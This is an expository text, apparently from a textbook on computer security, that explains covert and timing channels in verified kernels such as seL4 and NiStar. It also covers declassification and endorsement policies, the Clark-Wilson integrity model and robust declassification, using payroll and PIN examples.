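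Floating labels can also become covert channels, by the same trick as Fenton's program with its two `if` statements. A public program starts a public helper. A secret program signals a 1 by sending the helper data, which raises the helper's label to secret, and signals a 0 by doing nothing. The helper then contacts the public program only if the helper's label is still public. If no message arrives, the public program has received a 1, and its own label is still public.

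Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues applied the tool to ARINC 653, an industry standard for separating programs on aircraft computers. It detected all three covert channels that other researchers had found in the standard's communication interface. One came from missing permission checks, another from shared numbering and the third from error codes that revealed too much. Verification succeeded once the team fixed them.

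They also built NiStar, a kernel that follows the design of the earlier research system HiStar but closes some of its channels. In HiStar, a program can delete an object from a container it may write to, even if it may not write to the object. Another program that can read the object notices when it disappears, so the first program can send it a forbidden bit. HiStar allows such deletions so that someone can clear away abandoned objects. NiStar forbids them, and an administrator who wants the old behavior has to set up a trusted cleaning program with broad privileges. The kernel's rules are stricter because the exception has moved out of the kernel and into a program that runs on it.

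The proof of NiStar took fairly little effort. One person spent six weeks on the specification and proof, while several researchers had spent about six months building the kernel. The tool verified the kernel, which has 46 operations, in 72 minutes on a desktop processor. But the tool can find only the channels that its description of the interface includes. That description leaves out physical effects such as timing, and it assumes a single processor.

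### Timing leaks and the cache

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Suppose a simple one has ten slots, numbered 0 to 9, and the payroll and web partitions take turns using it. A malicious program in the payroll partition wants to send the digit 7 to an accomplice in the web partition. The accomplice first fills all ten slots with its own data. When the payroll partition gets its turn, the malicious program reads data that the processor stores in slot 7, which pushes out the accomplice's data. On its next turn, the accomplice times how long it takes to read each item back. Only the read for slot 7 is slow, so the accomplice can tell that the digit is 7.

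This attack, called prime-and-probe, doesn't contradict the seL4 theorem because, as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) points out, seL4's verification doesn't model time. In 2013, Murray and colleagues thought that systems on ordinary modern hardware could at best slow such timing channels down.

*Time Protection* (2018) goes further. It argues that an operating system should protect programs from timing leaks just as it protects their memory, and it tests a version of seL4 that tries to do so on Arm and x86 processors. The kernel resets the caches and other stored state inside the processor core whenever it switches partitions, so the accomplice's ten reads all take equally long whatever the payroll program did. Resetting a cache can take longer if it contains a lot of changed data, so the kernel also waits until the longest possible reset time has passed. It divides up the larger caches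 outside the core by assigning memory so that each partition uses its own part of the cache, a technique called page coloring. Each partition also gets its own copy of most of the kernel, because the kernel's code and data leave traces in the cache too.

The Arm and x86 processors contained some state that no available instruction could reset, so some leakage remained. Researchers later added a suitable reset instruction to an open-source processor. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) reports that the instruction increased the chip's area by only 0.4 percent and took no longer than clearing the main data cache.

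Buckley and colleagues then worked on a proof that partitions can't leak information through the processor's timing. Manufacturers don't specify the exact order in which a modern processor accesses memory, so nobody can predict it. The proof instead uses a deliberate overestimate of the addresses a partition might touch, and requires all of them to stay within that partition's share. The result holds if a secure model of the kernel tracks these addresses and the hardware meets a list of requirements.

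In 2023, the team was still connecting this result to the main seL4 proofs. The result also covers only completely isolated partitions on a single core. It would not cover the payroll company's three partitions, because the release program has to receive salaries and pass on the average.

*Granite* (2026) proves timing security for individual hardware modules and combines the results into a proof about the processor's instruction set, which can be joined to proofs about software. Such proofs could eventually replace some of the assumptions that kernel proofs must make about processors.

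### Where verified systems put their exceptions

The word "noninterference" covers different guarantees in these systems. *Noninterference specifications for secure systems* (Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues) compares eleven verified systems, none of which handles concurrency, and sorts their guarantees into four categories. Some prevent one program from learning that another did anything at all. Others, including seL4's, protect the contents of a program's data but allow other programs to learn some facts about its activity. A few of the systems have simple policies with no downgrading. PROSPER, for example, is a kernel with two partitions, and its noninterference proof covers the case where they don't communicate.

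Most of the systems need to release information, and Nelson and colleagues identify three ways the systems handle this. One is to leave the release outside the noninterference theorem. Ironclad, a system for secure network applications, does this with programs that use secret keys to produce public signatures. Noninterference covers the data going into the releasing component and the output of the rest of the application. A separate proof shows that the component computes what its specification requires.

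Another way is to weaken the theorem for particular operations. SFSCQ, a verified file system, keeps the contents of each user's files secret from other users. But if Alice transfers a file to Bob, he can then read contents that were secret from him. The proof has to include a special condition for this operation, and anyone relying on the theorem has to check that the condition is acceptable. Komodo, which runs programs in protected areas of memory, makes a similar allowance for the results they return.

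seL4 and NiStar instead write the exceptions into an intransitive policy. This makes the permitted routes visible, but Nelson and colleagues note that such policies can be hard to design and less intuitive than transitive ones.

A whole kernel can therefore satisfy a useful form of noninterference if people accept a fixed configuration and deal with timing separately, or if the kernel checks labels on every operation, as NiStar does. Its applications still have to publish averages, answer login attempts and accept new bank details. The kernel can force that information through particular programs, but somebody has to decide what those programs may release or accept.

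## Declassification: releasing part of a secret on purpose

Declassification deliberately lowers the confidentiality label of data so that more parties may learn it. Suppose the payroll company's employees type a four-digit PIN into its website to see their payslips. The stored PIN is secret, but the reply has to be public because a stranger may be at the keyboard. The login program could contain this line:

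```
ok := declassify(guess = pin, public)
```

The variable `pin` has a secret label, so the result of comparing anything with it would normally be secret too. The system first checks whether the program has the authority to relax that label. If it does, the program evaluates the release expression, `guess = pin`, and stores the result, true or false, in `ok` with a public label.

`declassify` changes only the label, since the comparison gives the same answer without it. The PIN stays secret, so the compiler still rejects a later line that copies it to the website. The program may branch on `ok` and display "accepted" or "refused", because `ok` is public. Whether the release is safe depends on who has the authority to declassify and what the expression reveals.

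### Who may relax a label

In older systems, a trusted subject could lower any label it was exempt from, and everybody had to trust it. Myers and Liskov, in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, point out that this doesn't work when the parties distrust each other and there is no authority that they all accept. In their model, a label is a set of policies, each naming an owner and the readers that owner allows. A person may read the data only if every policy allows it. Data derived from two sources carries the policies of both, so the join of two labels is their union.

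A process runs with the authority of certain people or organizations, or of none. It may add readers to the policies those parties own, or remove those policies, but it can't weaken anyone else's.

In Myers and Liskov's example, Bob wants help with his taxes. His figures carry the label {Bob: Bob}, which means Bob owns the policy and is the only reader. A firm called Preparer supplies a program, WebTax, that fills in tax forms using the firm's secret database, labeled {Preparer: Preparer}. The finished form depends on both sources, so its label is {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}. Nobody can read it, since each policy excludes the other party. WebTax uses Preparer's authority to make a copy of the form without Preparer's policy. The copy is labeled {Bob: Bob}, so Bob can read it. WebTax can't remove Bob's policy, so it can't send his figures out over the network, which accepts only data with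 no policies attached.

The formal rule uses a label A, which contains one policy for each party whose authority the process holds. Each of these policies allows no readers, which makes it the strictest that its owner could impose. The process may change a label L₁ to L₂ if

L₁ → L₂ ⊔ A,

where the arrow again means "may flow to". For WebTax, A is {Preparer: }. If L₂ is {Bob: Bob}, the right-hand side is {Bob: Bob; Preparer: }, which is at least as strict as the form's original label, so the system allows the change. If L₂ is the empty label, the right-hand side contains nothing that enforces Bob's policy, and the system refuses.

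Bob therefore doesn't have to inspect WebTax's code, but he must trust the computer it runs on and the tool that checks it. Preparer must trust the part of WebTax that uses Preparer's authority, and can limit the risk by giving that authority only to a short routine that releases the finished form. Myers and Liskov built the model into Jif, an extension of Java. Jif's compiler checks most flows before the program runs, and a declassification also requires a run-time check of the process's authority.

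The model leaves the reasons for a release to the owner, so the labels are still valid even if Preparer's routine copies half the database into Bob's tax form.

### What one answer about a PIN reveals

There are 10,000 four-digit PINs. If they are all equally likely, an attacker who knows nothing about the PIN is missing log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits of information. One bit is what a yes-or-no answer provides when both answers are equally likely. The answer to "is the PIN 4821?" is almost certain to be no, so on average it reveals only

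(1/10,000) × log₂ 10,000 + (9,999/10,000) × log₂ (10,000/9,999) ≈ 0.0015 bits.

A wrong guess rules out one candidate and leaves 9,999. If the website locks an account after three wrong guesses, the attacker has a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting in.

Suppose the programmer releases `pin >= guess` instead of `guess = pin`. The attacker tries 5,000, and the answer eliminates half the candidates, revealing one bit. Each further guess halves the rest. Fourteen answers are always enough to find the PIN, because they can distinguish 2¹⁴ = 16,384 values and there are only 10,000 PINs. Thirteen answers can distinguish only 8,192.

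The two release expressions use the same secret, return the same kind of answer and get the same public label, but one exposes the PIN in fourteen questions and the other may need thousands. A reviewer has to read the expressions as well as their labels to see this difference.

Fredrikson's *Lecture Notes on Relaxing Noninterference* describes an earlier attempt to make a safe exception for equality tests. Volpano and Smith added a `match` operation to a programming language and let its result be public even when it tests a secret. They proved that no program can reliably copy secrets of every length into a public variable in time polynomial in the secret's length. A secret of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values, and each failed match eliminates only one of them. Fredrikson asks students what would happen if the language offered "less than" instead. The theorem would no longer hold, because the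 halving strategy needs only about k questions.

This theorem is reassuring for long secrets but not for PINs. A loop that counts up from 0 finds any four-digit PIN within 10,000 tests, which takes a computer almost no time, so the account's protection comes from the lock after three guesses. The figure of 0.03 percent also assumes that people choose PINs at random, but Fredrikson notes that they tend to choose passwords that are easy to guess.

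Counting bits can mislead in another way. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, argues that the usual averages give poor guarantees against an attacker who tries to guess a secret in one attempt. For example, a faulty website that displays the PIN whenever it is divisible by 8, and otherwise displays nothing, leaks about 1.8 bits on average. Another that displays the remainder when the PIN is divided by 4 leaks exactly 2 bits. The second website leaks more on average, but it leaves 2,500 candidates, so a single guess succeeds 0.04 percent of the time, while the first reveals the whole PIN one time in eight.

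### What, who, where and when

By the mid-2000s, researchers had proposed many policies for controlling releases, but how the policies related to each other was often unclear. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sorted them into four dimensions: what a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. A policy that controls one dimension can fail if it doesn't restrict the others.

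| Dimension | Example of a policy | How a program can obey it and still leak |
|---|---|---|
| What | A purchase may reveal at most four digits of a card number | An attacker asks for different digits at each purchase and collects the whole number |
| Who | Only a process with Preparer's authority may relax Preparer's policy | An attacker manipulates that process into releasing the wrong data |
| Where | Salaries may reach the website only through the release program | The release program publishes the whole salary file |
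| When | A shop may release the key to a film only after the customer has paid | After payment, the program releases the keys to all the other films too |

The card example comes from Sabelfeld and Sands. The failure under "who" needs its own conditions because the attacker there takes part in the program instead of just watching it.

The best-known policy for "what" is delimited release, which Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, define by adding one condition to noninterference. Let e₁ to eₙ be all the expressions that a program declassifies to public. With ≈ again meaning that two memories agree on the public variables, the program satisfies delimited release if the following holds for all starting memories m₁ and m₂:

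Suppose m₁ ≈ m₂, and each of e₁ to eₙ has the same value in m₁ as in m₂. If the two runs finish in m₁′ and m₂′, then m₁′ ≈ m₂′.

Suppose a company has two employees, whose secret salaries are `a` and `b`, and it publishes their average on its website. In one run they earn 4,000 and 6,000, and in another they both earn 5,000. The average is 5,000 either way, so the website must look the same after both runs. If the averages differ, the definition allows the website to differ too.

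Sabelfeld and Myers use the definition to detect what they call laundering, in which a program misuses a legitimate release to reveal something else. This program launders a salary:

```
b := a;
notice := declassify((a + b) / 2)
```

The release expression is still the average, but by the time the program evaluates it, both variables hold the first employee's salary. The program fails the test because the website shows 4,000 in the first run and 5,000 in the second, even though the averages in the two starting memories were equal. Sabelfeld and Myers also present a type system that enforces delimited release, mainly by forbidding a program from changing a variable before using it in a release. This rule excludes some harmless programs, including one that replaces a secret number with its remainder after division by 2 and then releases the result.

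Delimited release limits only how much a program may reveal, so a program that reveals nothing also satisfies it. That may be unacceptable if the law or a contract requires the release. *Required Information Release* (Chong, 2012) considers a payment system that must print the last four digits of a card number. One faulty program in the paper prints every number from 0 to 9,999 in order. The right digits are always somewhere in the output, but a reader learns nothing because every card produces the same list. The paper therefore proposes a second condition, that a reader must be able to work out the released information by a simple method. Together with delimited release, this sets both a minimum and a maximum on what the program reveals.

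Delimited release also ignores where a program reveals the information. In the next program, `copy` is another secret variable:

```
copy := pin;
pin := 0;
notice := declassify(pin);
pin := copy;
notice := pin
```

The marked release reveals only a zero, but the last line, which is not marked as a release, publishes the real PIN. Delimited release accepts this program because the expression `pin` appears in a release, which lets the program reveal the PIN's starting value anywhere. *Gradual Release* (Askarov and Sabelfeld, 2007) rejects the program with a policy for "where". It represents an attacker's knowledge as the set of starting memories that fit everything the attacker has seen so far. This set may shrink only when the program performs a marked release. Unlike delimited release, gradual release doesn't limit what a marked release reveals, so it accepts the program that launders a salary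 through the average.

A policy can cover several dimensions at once. In *Expressive Declassification Policies and Modular Static Enforcement*, Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg give the example of a clinic that sends information to an insurer. The clinic may release a patient's diagnosis but not the doctor's notes, and only at one marked line of the program. The record must be the latest version, finalized by the doctor. An audit log entry must precede the release, and both the bookkeeper and the insurer's representative must have valid credentials. A type checker examines most of the program, and only the short pieces that release information and the conditions attached to them need more laborious verification.

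### Four tests for a definition

With so many definitions available, Sabelfeld and Sands suggest four principles for checking whether a definition of secure release is sensible.

Semantic consistency means that replacing code that contains no releases with code that does the same thing must not affect whether the program counts as secure. The line `if salary > salary then notice := 0` never does anything, so deleting it should make no difference. But some definitions count a program as secure only if it passes a particular type checker, and a typical checker rejects this line because it assigns to a public variable after testing a secret.

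Conservativity requires a definition to agree with noninterference about every program that contains no releases. Definitions that depend on a type checker also fail this requirement, since the same line satisfies noninterference.

According to the principle of monotonicity of release, marking another release in a secure program must not make the program insecure. A definition of security can violate this principle by assuming that attackers notice every release, even one that reveals nothing. Suppose a program checks whether a salary is exactly 4,200 and assigns `notice` to itself either way, and the programmer marks the assignment as a release only in the branch for 4,200. The program still does nothing, but under such a definition attackers can learn from the mark which branch it took.

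The last principle, non-occlusion, says that a release must not hide another leak. To show why it is necessary, Sabelfeld and Sands describe a naive definition: a program is secure if any two runs that start with the same public data look the same, unless at least one of them performs a release. This satisfies the other three principles. But it also accepts the following program:

```
notice := declassify((a + b) / 2);
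notice := a
```

Every run releases data in the first line, so the naive definition doesn't cover the second line, which publishes an individual salary. Delimited release rules out this leak because two runs can have the same average but different values of `a`.

However, delimited release doesn't fully satisfy non-occlusion. If a release appears in a branch that can never run, its expression still counts as released, so the program is allowed to reveal that expression's value through an ordinary assignment elsewhere. Sabelfeld and Sands treat the failure of a principle as a sign of a possible weakness worth investigating, and don't insist that every definition satisfy all four.

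### Whether one exception ruins the guarantee

A skeptic can object that even one exception destroys the guarantee of noninterference. The program `notice := declassify(a)` publishes a whole salary yet satisfies delimited release, so it isn't obvious what it still means to call a program "secure".

Delimited release is a weaker guarantee than noninterference, but it is still exact. If two runs start with the same public data and the same values for the released expressions, the observer can't tell them apart. For example, if a company of ten people publishes only its average salary, readers learn only the average and what they can work out from it. They can't tell whether two employees have swapped salaries. Sabelfeld and Myers prove that delimited release is the same as noninterference for programs that contain no releases.

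Fredrikson describes the guarantee in terms of the starting memories that an attacker can't rule out. Under noninterference, every value of the secret remains possible. Delimited release guarantees only that the attacker can't rule out any starting memory that gives the public variables and the released expressions the same values as the real one.

The definition also prevents a release expression from misrepresenting what a program reveals. Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of a program that replaces a secret number with 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even, then releases whether the result equals 1. Someone reading the release expression would think the program reveals whether the secret was 1, but it reveals whether the secret was odd. Delimited release rejects the program until the programmer writes the odd-or-even test in the release expression. A reviewer can therefore learn the most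 that a checked program can reveal by reading only its release expressions.

The definition doesn't determine whether a release is wise. If a company with two employees publishes their average salary, each can use their own salary to calculate the other's. The guarantee is useful only if someone has considered what the released expressions reveal to people who already have related information.

It can also be hard to see how much an expression permits. Suppose a company declares that it will release encrypted salaries. With a fixed key, different salaries always produce different ciphertexts, so two runs with the same ciphertext must also have the same salary. As Sabelfeld and Sands point out, delimited release therefore accepts a program that publishes the salary unencrypted. Like noninterference, delimited release does not account for how hard it is to recover the salary from the ciphertext.

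### Releases that add up

Delimited release's guarantee covers only a single run. A program that loops through every PIN in one run fails the test, because it changes `guess` between releases and the final value depends on more than the first comparison. But an attacker can run the ordinary login program many times with a different guess each time. Each run satisfies delimited release, even if the program releases `pin >= guess` and the attacker knows the full PIN after the fourteenth run.

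Two averages can also reveal one person's salary when compared, even if the policy allows each release. Suppose a company of ten people publishes an average salary of 4,600. An eleventh person joins, nobody else's pay changes, and the company publishes a new average of 4,700. The total has risen from 46,000 to 51,700, so the new employee earns 5,700.

Limiting the number of releases helps, as the lock on the PIN does. Hackage's *SecLib.Declassification*, a library for the programming language Haskell, includes a function for this, `ntimes`. But the limit has to cover everything the attacker can reach. If 10,000 employees have random PINs and the website allows three guesses per account, an attacker who makes three guesses on every account can expect to open about three of them. Charging for each release can also help. Myers and Liskov note that Bob could learn about Preparer's database by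 requesting many tax forms and comparing them, but that this does Preparer no harm if each form costs more than the information in it is worth.

A policy for repeated releases also has to specify when the counting starts again. Banerjee and colleagues discuss this problem for an electronic wallet that reveals whether it holds enough money for a purchase. Each purchase changes the balance, so a rule against changing a secret before its release would make the wallet useless after one payment. They suggest dividing the wallet's use into sessions and applying the policy to the balance at the start of each one, but leave a full treatment of sessions to future work. Many permitted purchases could still reveal the entire balance.

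## Endorsement: accepting untrusted data as trusted

Endorsement deliberately raises the integrity label of data so that a program may use it as trusted. When an employee of the payroll company types her new account number into the web form, for example, the number has an untrusted label, but the payment orders accept only trusted data. The payroll program could contain this line:

```
account := endorse(check(form_account, account), trusted)
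```

The function `check` returns the new number if there is good reason to accept it, and otherwise returns the old one. The check has to happen inside the endorsement, because if the program instead branched on the form's contents and assigned to `account` inside the branch, the compiler would reject the assignment as an implicit flow from untrusted to trusted.

Relabeling data doesn't improve it. In the formal rules in *Confidentiality and Integrity Policies* (Askarov, Bielova and colleagues, 2011), `endorse` stores the same value that an ordinary assignment would. If the account belonged to a thief before the endorsement, it still does afterwards, but now the company will pay wages into it. Safety therefore depends entirely on the reason for accepting the value.

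Myers and Liskov's labels can limit who may endorse data. *Information Integrity Policies*, by Li, Mao and Zdancewic, describes the integrity version, in which each policy names an owner and the people the owner believes could have modified the data. An empty label means that anyone could have modified it. In one example, a function takes a number from any source, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and endorses the result as fully trusted by Alice. The compiler accepts the function only if it runs with Alice's authority.

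### What each reason establishes

Before paying wages into the new account, the company wants to know that the account number is well formed, that the account belongs to the employee, and that she asked for the change. Each of the usual reasons for accepting data leaves at least one of these points unconfirmed.

| Reason | What it establishes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format validation | The number has the right length and its check digits fit | A thief's own account number also passes |
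| Comparison with an independent source | The bank's records give the employee as the account holder | The records may be wrong, and she may not have asked for the change |
| Agreement among several sources | No single source invented the value | The sources may all have copied the same mistake |
| Human review | A clerk sees nothing suspicious | The clerk knows only what the screen shows, and may approve hundreds of requests a day |

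Comparison works well when the data describes something that people can inspect. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* gives the example of a stock list, which a company can check by counting the goods in its warehouse. But the data has to be compared against a source that is independent of whoever supplied it. If the clerk confirms a new account number by calling a phone number from the same form, a thief who filled in the form will answer.

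Agreement also depends on independence. Suppose the company pays some staff abroad and looks up the exchange rate on three websites. An attacker has a 1 percent chance of corrupting each site, and the attempts are independent. If the program accepts any rate that two sites agree on, the attacker needs to corrupt at least two, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03 percent. If all three sites copy their rates from one supplier, and the attacker has a 1 percent chance of corrupting that supplier, the chance is still 1 percent. Requiring all three independent sites to agree would reduce it to one in a million, but then an attacker who corrupts any one site can stop the company from getting a rate at all, and the chance of that is about 3 percent.

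The same condition applies to separation of duties, the business practice of requiring two people to complete a transaction. Li and colleagues note that it helps only if the two people don't influence each other. For example, a manager who signs whatever the clerk submits adds no protection.

Li and colleagues mention a correct digital signature as a way to verify that data from the network is safe to endorse, but a signature shows only that someone with the signing key signed exactly these bits. If the employee mistypes her account number and signs the request, the signature is still valid. A thief who steals her key can sign requests too, and an attacker who resends an old signed request will succeed unless the program also checks a date or serial number.

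So a signature is a good reason to endorse only if the company already trusts the signer on the matter in question. It does help establish whether the employee asked for the change, which format validation and the bank's records don't show. A careful `check` would combine all three.

### The Clark-Wilson model

In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published the first full security model built around accepting untrusted data. Their paper argued that the US Defense Department's security criteria emphasized confidentiality and neglected the integrity that businesses need, according to Ruthberg and Polk's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* (1989).

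The model calls records whose validity matters, such as account balances, constrained data items. All other data, including whatever customers type or write, are unconstrained data items. Only certified programs, called transformation procedures, may change constrained items. Other programs, called integrity verification procedures, confirm that the constrained items are valid at a given moment.

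Endorsement happens where a transformation procedure takes an unconstrained item as input. For every possible value of that input, the procedure must either convert it into valid constrained data or reject it.

Suppose a small bank keeps all its customers' money in a vault. Its constrained items are the customers' balances, a record of the cash in the vault, and a log. The verification procedure adds up the balances and compares the total with the vault record and a hand count of the cash. One morning, all three figures are 10,000.

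A customer hands a teller some banknotes and a paper form that reads "account 417, deposit 200". The form is an unconstrained item. The teller counts the notes and runs the deposit procedure, which checks that account 417 exists, that the amount is positive, and that it equals the teller's count. The procedure then adds 200 to the balance and to the vault record and writes a log entry. The balances now add up to 10,200, which matches the vault record.

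The words "every possible value" matter because some customers will write things that no honest customer would. Without the second check, a deposit of −200 would work as a withdrawal. Without the third, a customer could write 2,000 on the form but hand over only 200. If any check fails, the procedure rejects the form and leaves the balances unchanged.

The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the verification procedure confirms that the constrained items are valid at the start, only certified procedures can change them, and each certified procedure keeps valid items valid. Then the items are still valid after any number of transactions.

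Valid input can still be wrong. If a customer writes a neighbor's account number by mistake, the input passes every check and the totals still agree, but the money goes to the neighbor. The model can't prevent this, but it requires each procedure to log enough to reconstruct what it did, so the bank can find the mistake and reverse it.

Clark and Wilson's model also restricts which users may run each procedure. The system authenticates each user and keeps a list of triples, each linking a user, a procedure and the items the user may change with it. The teller may use the deposit procedure on balances but has no triple for the procedure that sets interest rates. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it, so a dishonest employee can't approve a faulty deposit procedure and then profit by running it.

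Certification is the difficult part. Li and colleagues point out that a security officer usually has to do it manually, which is slow and error-prone in a large system and impractical for programs that people download and run immediately. *Toward Automated Information Flow Integrity Verification for Security Critical Applications* (Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer, 2006) also identifies the model's requirement to formally verify programs as a burden. A later variant, CW-Lite, relaxes this requirement.

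Specialists who discussed the Clark-Wilson model at a workshop in October 1987 called it a good beginning but not a sufficient foundation for an integrity policy. Clark and Wilson later suggested that "integrity framework" might describe it better than "integrity model". At a second workshop in 1989, with 66 participants, there was still strong opposition to writing an integrity counterpart to the Defense Department's criteria, because people thought it was premature. The group that studied models reported that the theory of confidentiality didn't carry over well to integrity.

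### Where integrity stops mirroring confidentiality

Li and colleagues explain one reason for that mismatch with a function that adds two trusted numbers, `a + b`, and returns a result labeled trusted. If the function's author changes it to `a - b`, or even `a - a`, the result is wrong, but the program still satisfies noninterference and passes the flow check because the result depends only on trusted inputs.

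Confidentiality has no equivalent problem. A program that miscalculates with a secret but keeps the result secret reveals nothing, and Li and colleagues compare its mistake to shredding a sheet of paper with secrets on it. So Bob, in Myers and Liskov's tax example, can keep his figures private without inspecting WebTax's code. But labels can't prevent WebTax from calculating the wrong tax. Li and colleagues suggest treating anything untrusted code returns as untrusted input, so Bob would need a reason to endorse the form before filing it.

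They conclude that "integrity" covers three kinds of policy:

| Policy | Definition | Payroll example |
|---|---|---|
| Program correctness | For every input, the output is what the specification requires | Each payment equals the contracted salary |
| Noninterference | Changing untrusted inputs never changes trusted outputs | Nothing in the web form affects a payment |
| Data invariant | If the data has a certain property before the program runs, it still has it afterwards | The payments add up to the monthly budget |

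A bug that swaps two employees' salaries violates only correctness, because the total is still right and the web form did not influence the error. A program that lets a visitor to the web form move 500 from one salary to another also preserves the total, but it violates noninterference. Clark and Wilson's model can accept the deposit form because it is mainly about data invariants. An endorsement gives up noninterference for one value, and checks like those in the deposit procedure enforce an invariant instead.

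Invariants are often easy to enforce while a program runs. Suppose the data should have a property φ, and a program f turns valid data a into f(a). Li and colleagues describe a wrapper that computes f(a), keeps the result if φ holds, and restores a otherwise. The payroll run then either completes with the right total or changes nothing. Proving in advance that f always preserves φ avoids the test, but such proofs quickly become intractable when φ involves arithmetic.

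Askarov and colleagues argue that invariants are a special case of correctness, since both relate the memory before a single run to the memory after it. "This variable doesn't change" and "if this variable starts positive, it ends positive" both have this form. Noninterference instead compares two runs, so a test of the final data can confirm that the payments add up but can't show that no stranger influenced them.

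### Limiting an endorsement

Sabelfeld and Sands suggest that the four dimensions they use to classify releases (what, who, where and when) also apply to endorsement.

Askarov and colleagues turn the idea of "what" into an exact condition, delimited endorsement, by reversing delimited release. Take two runs that start with the same trusted data and the same values for every endorsed expression. If both finish, they must end with the same trusted data. Suppose the company's form has one field for an account number and another for a comment, and the company means to endorse only the account number. This program launders the comment:

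```
form_account := form_comment;
account := endorse(form_account, trusted)
```

Two runs with the same account number but different comments end with different trusted data, so the program fails the condition. Askarov and colleagues enforce the condition with a monitor that records the starting value of each endorsed expression and stops the program if the value is different at endorsement. For programs that read input as they run, the monitor must instead compare against the most recent input.

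On the question of "who", ownership of labels limits whose trust a program can raise, but an attacker might still manipulate an authorized program. Suppose the web form contains a hidden field that selects which check the server applies, and a thief sets it to "none". Sabelfeld and Sands propose robust endorsement, which forbids untrusted data from influencing the decision to endorse. They point out that declassification has the same restriction, rather than a mirror image of it, because both operations are privileged and an attacker should control neither. Another condition, transparent endorsement, concerns whether the supplier of a value could read everything it may contain.

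A "where" policy might let new account numbers reach the payment orders only through a program run by the personnel department, or only at marked lines of code. As with releases, controlling where the numbers pass through doesn't ensure that the code there checks them sensibly.

"When" policies also suit endorsement. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of trusting data only after verifying its signature, and the payroll company might also wait a week so that the employee can object to a change she didn't request. But one kind of "when" policy for secrets doesn't carry over well. It is useful to know that an attacker can't recover a secret in any reasonable amount of computing time, but Sabelfeld and Sands see less use for knowing that data stays untrusted for that long.

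### Whether endorsement is just input validation

Labeling input and marking each check with `endorse` gives programmers a way to find the checks and to notice when one is missing. Programmers were checking input long before they began to label it, and the check is the same code with or without the label. A bad check is equally dangerous either way.

Suppose the payroll company accepts new account numbers through its web form and spreadsheets, and the programmers validate both. Later, someone adds a mobile app and forgets the check. In an ordinary language, the program compiles, and a thief can use the app to redirect wages. If the app's input is labeled untrusted, the compiler rejects the assignment to `account` because the input hasn't been endorsed. The compiler also catches implicit flows from that input.

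Li and colleagues mention that even a scheme with only two labels, tainted and untainted, has detected format-string vulnerabilities. These arise when a program passes a user's text to a printing function that interprets parts of the text as commands.

Because endorsements are marked, a reviewer can also search for the keyword to find every place where the program raises trust, then concentrate on the reasons for each one. SELinux's example policy had no list of such places, so Jaeger and colleagues needed a special program to find them.

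The compiler can't check whether those reasons are good, however. `endorse(form_account, trusted)` compiles even if the program never checks the value, as long as the program has the authority. In an example from Li and colleagues, the administrator's own program endorses an arbitrary number and uses it as a position in a table, and the type checker accepts it. The search for missing endorsements also works only if the inputs are labeled correctly. If the programmer who adds the mobile app declares its input trusted, the search won't find a problem.

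A plain "trusted" label also does not specify what the data is trusted for. A name that is safe to print on a payslip may contain characters that a database would execute as a command. If the program endorses the name for the payslip and later inserts it into a database command, the compiler treats it as trusted in both places. Separate labels for the two uses would catch the mistake, but programmers would have more endorsements to write and review.

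## Conditions that stop attackers from steering the exceptions

Suppose the law requires the payroll company to publish its director's salary. A trusted program has the authority to release it, but the programmer reuses an old web page that submits a hidden field called `row`:

```
if row = 1 then chosen := director_salary
else chosen := clerk_salary;
notice := declassify(chosen, public)
```

The page always sends 1. A visitor who edits the page before submitting it can send 2, and the clerk's salary then appears on the website. The visitor doesn't need the authority to declassify anything, because the company's own program releases whichever secret the visitor chooses.

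Both salaries are secret, so the mistake shows up only in the integrity labels. The web form is untrusted, so the implicit flow from `row` makes `chosen` untrusted too. A condition that prevents this attack therefore has to restrict declassification according to integrity. Endorsement needs a condition based on confidentiality, which researchers didn't formulate until 2017.

### Robust declassification

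Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers introduced robust declassification in 2001 for abstract models of systems. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, by Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, extended it to programs. A program satisfies the condition if an attacker who interferes with it learns no more than one who only watches it. A reviewer can then work out what the program reveals when nobody interferes, without having to imagine every possible attack.

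To make this exact, Myers and colleagues leave holes in the program where an attacker may insert code. The inserted code can read and change data that is public and untrusted, but it can't declassify anything. A program is robust if the following holds for all starting memories m₁ and m₂ and all attacks a and a′:

If the attacker sees no difference between the runs from m₁ and m₂ with attack a, then the attacker sees no difference with a′ either.

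Take two memories that differ only in the clerk's salary. If the attacker leaves `row` at 1, the website shows the director's salary both times. If the attacker changes it to 2, the website shows 4,000 in one run and 5,000 in the other. The program is therefore not robust. (The full definition also requires the runs with attack a to finish. Otherwise an attacker who foolishly inserted an endless loop would learn nothing, and a harmless program would fail the test because other attackers learn more.)

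The compiler enforces robustness by requiring that both the data and the program-counter label be trusted at every declassification. The program-counter label tracks what influenced whether the program reached that line.

The salary program breaks the first requirement. It satisfies the second, because the last line runs regardless of what `row` contains. Myers and colleagues show that an earlier type system by Zdancewic, which checked only the program-counter label, accepted a program with the same fault.

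Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, give an example that breaks the second requirement. A service holds new data that it must not release before a certain time:

```
if request_time >= embargo_time
then reply := declassify(new_data, public)
else reply := old_data
```

If the requester supplies `request_time`, they can claim that the embargo is over and get the data early. The data is trusted, but the decision to release it depends on an untrusted number.

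Myers and colleagues proved that every program that meets both requirements and the usual flow rules is robust. The result covers attacks that other controls miss. In Myers and Liskov's model, only a process with the owner's authority can relax a policy, but an attacker may still influence that process. Intransitive policies, like those in the seL4 proof, fix the route a secret takes but don't restrict who chooses which secret is sent.

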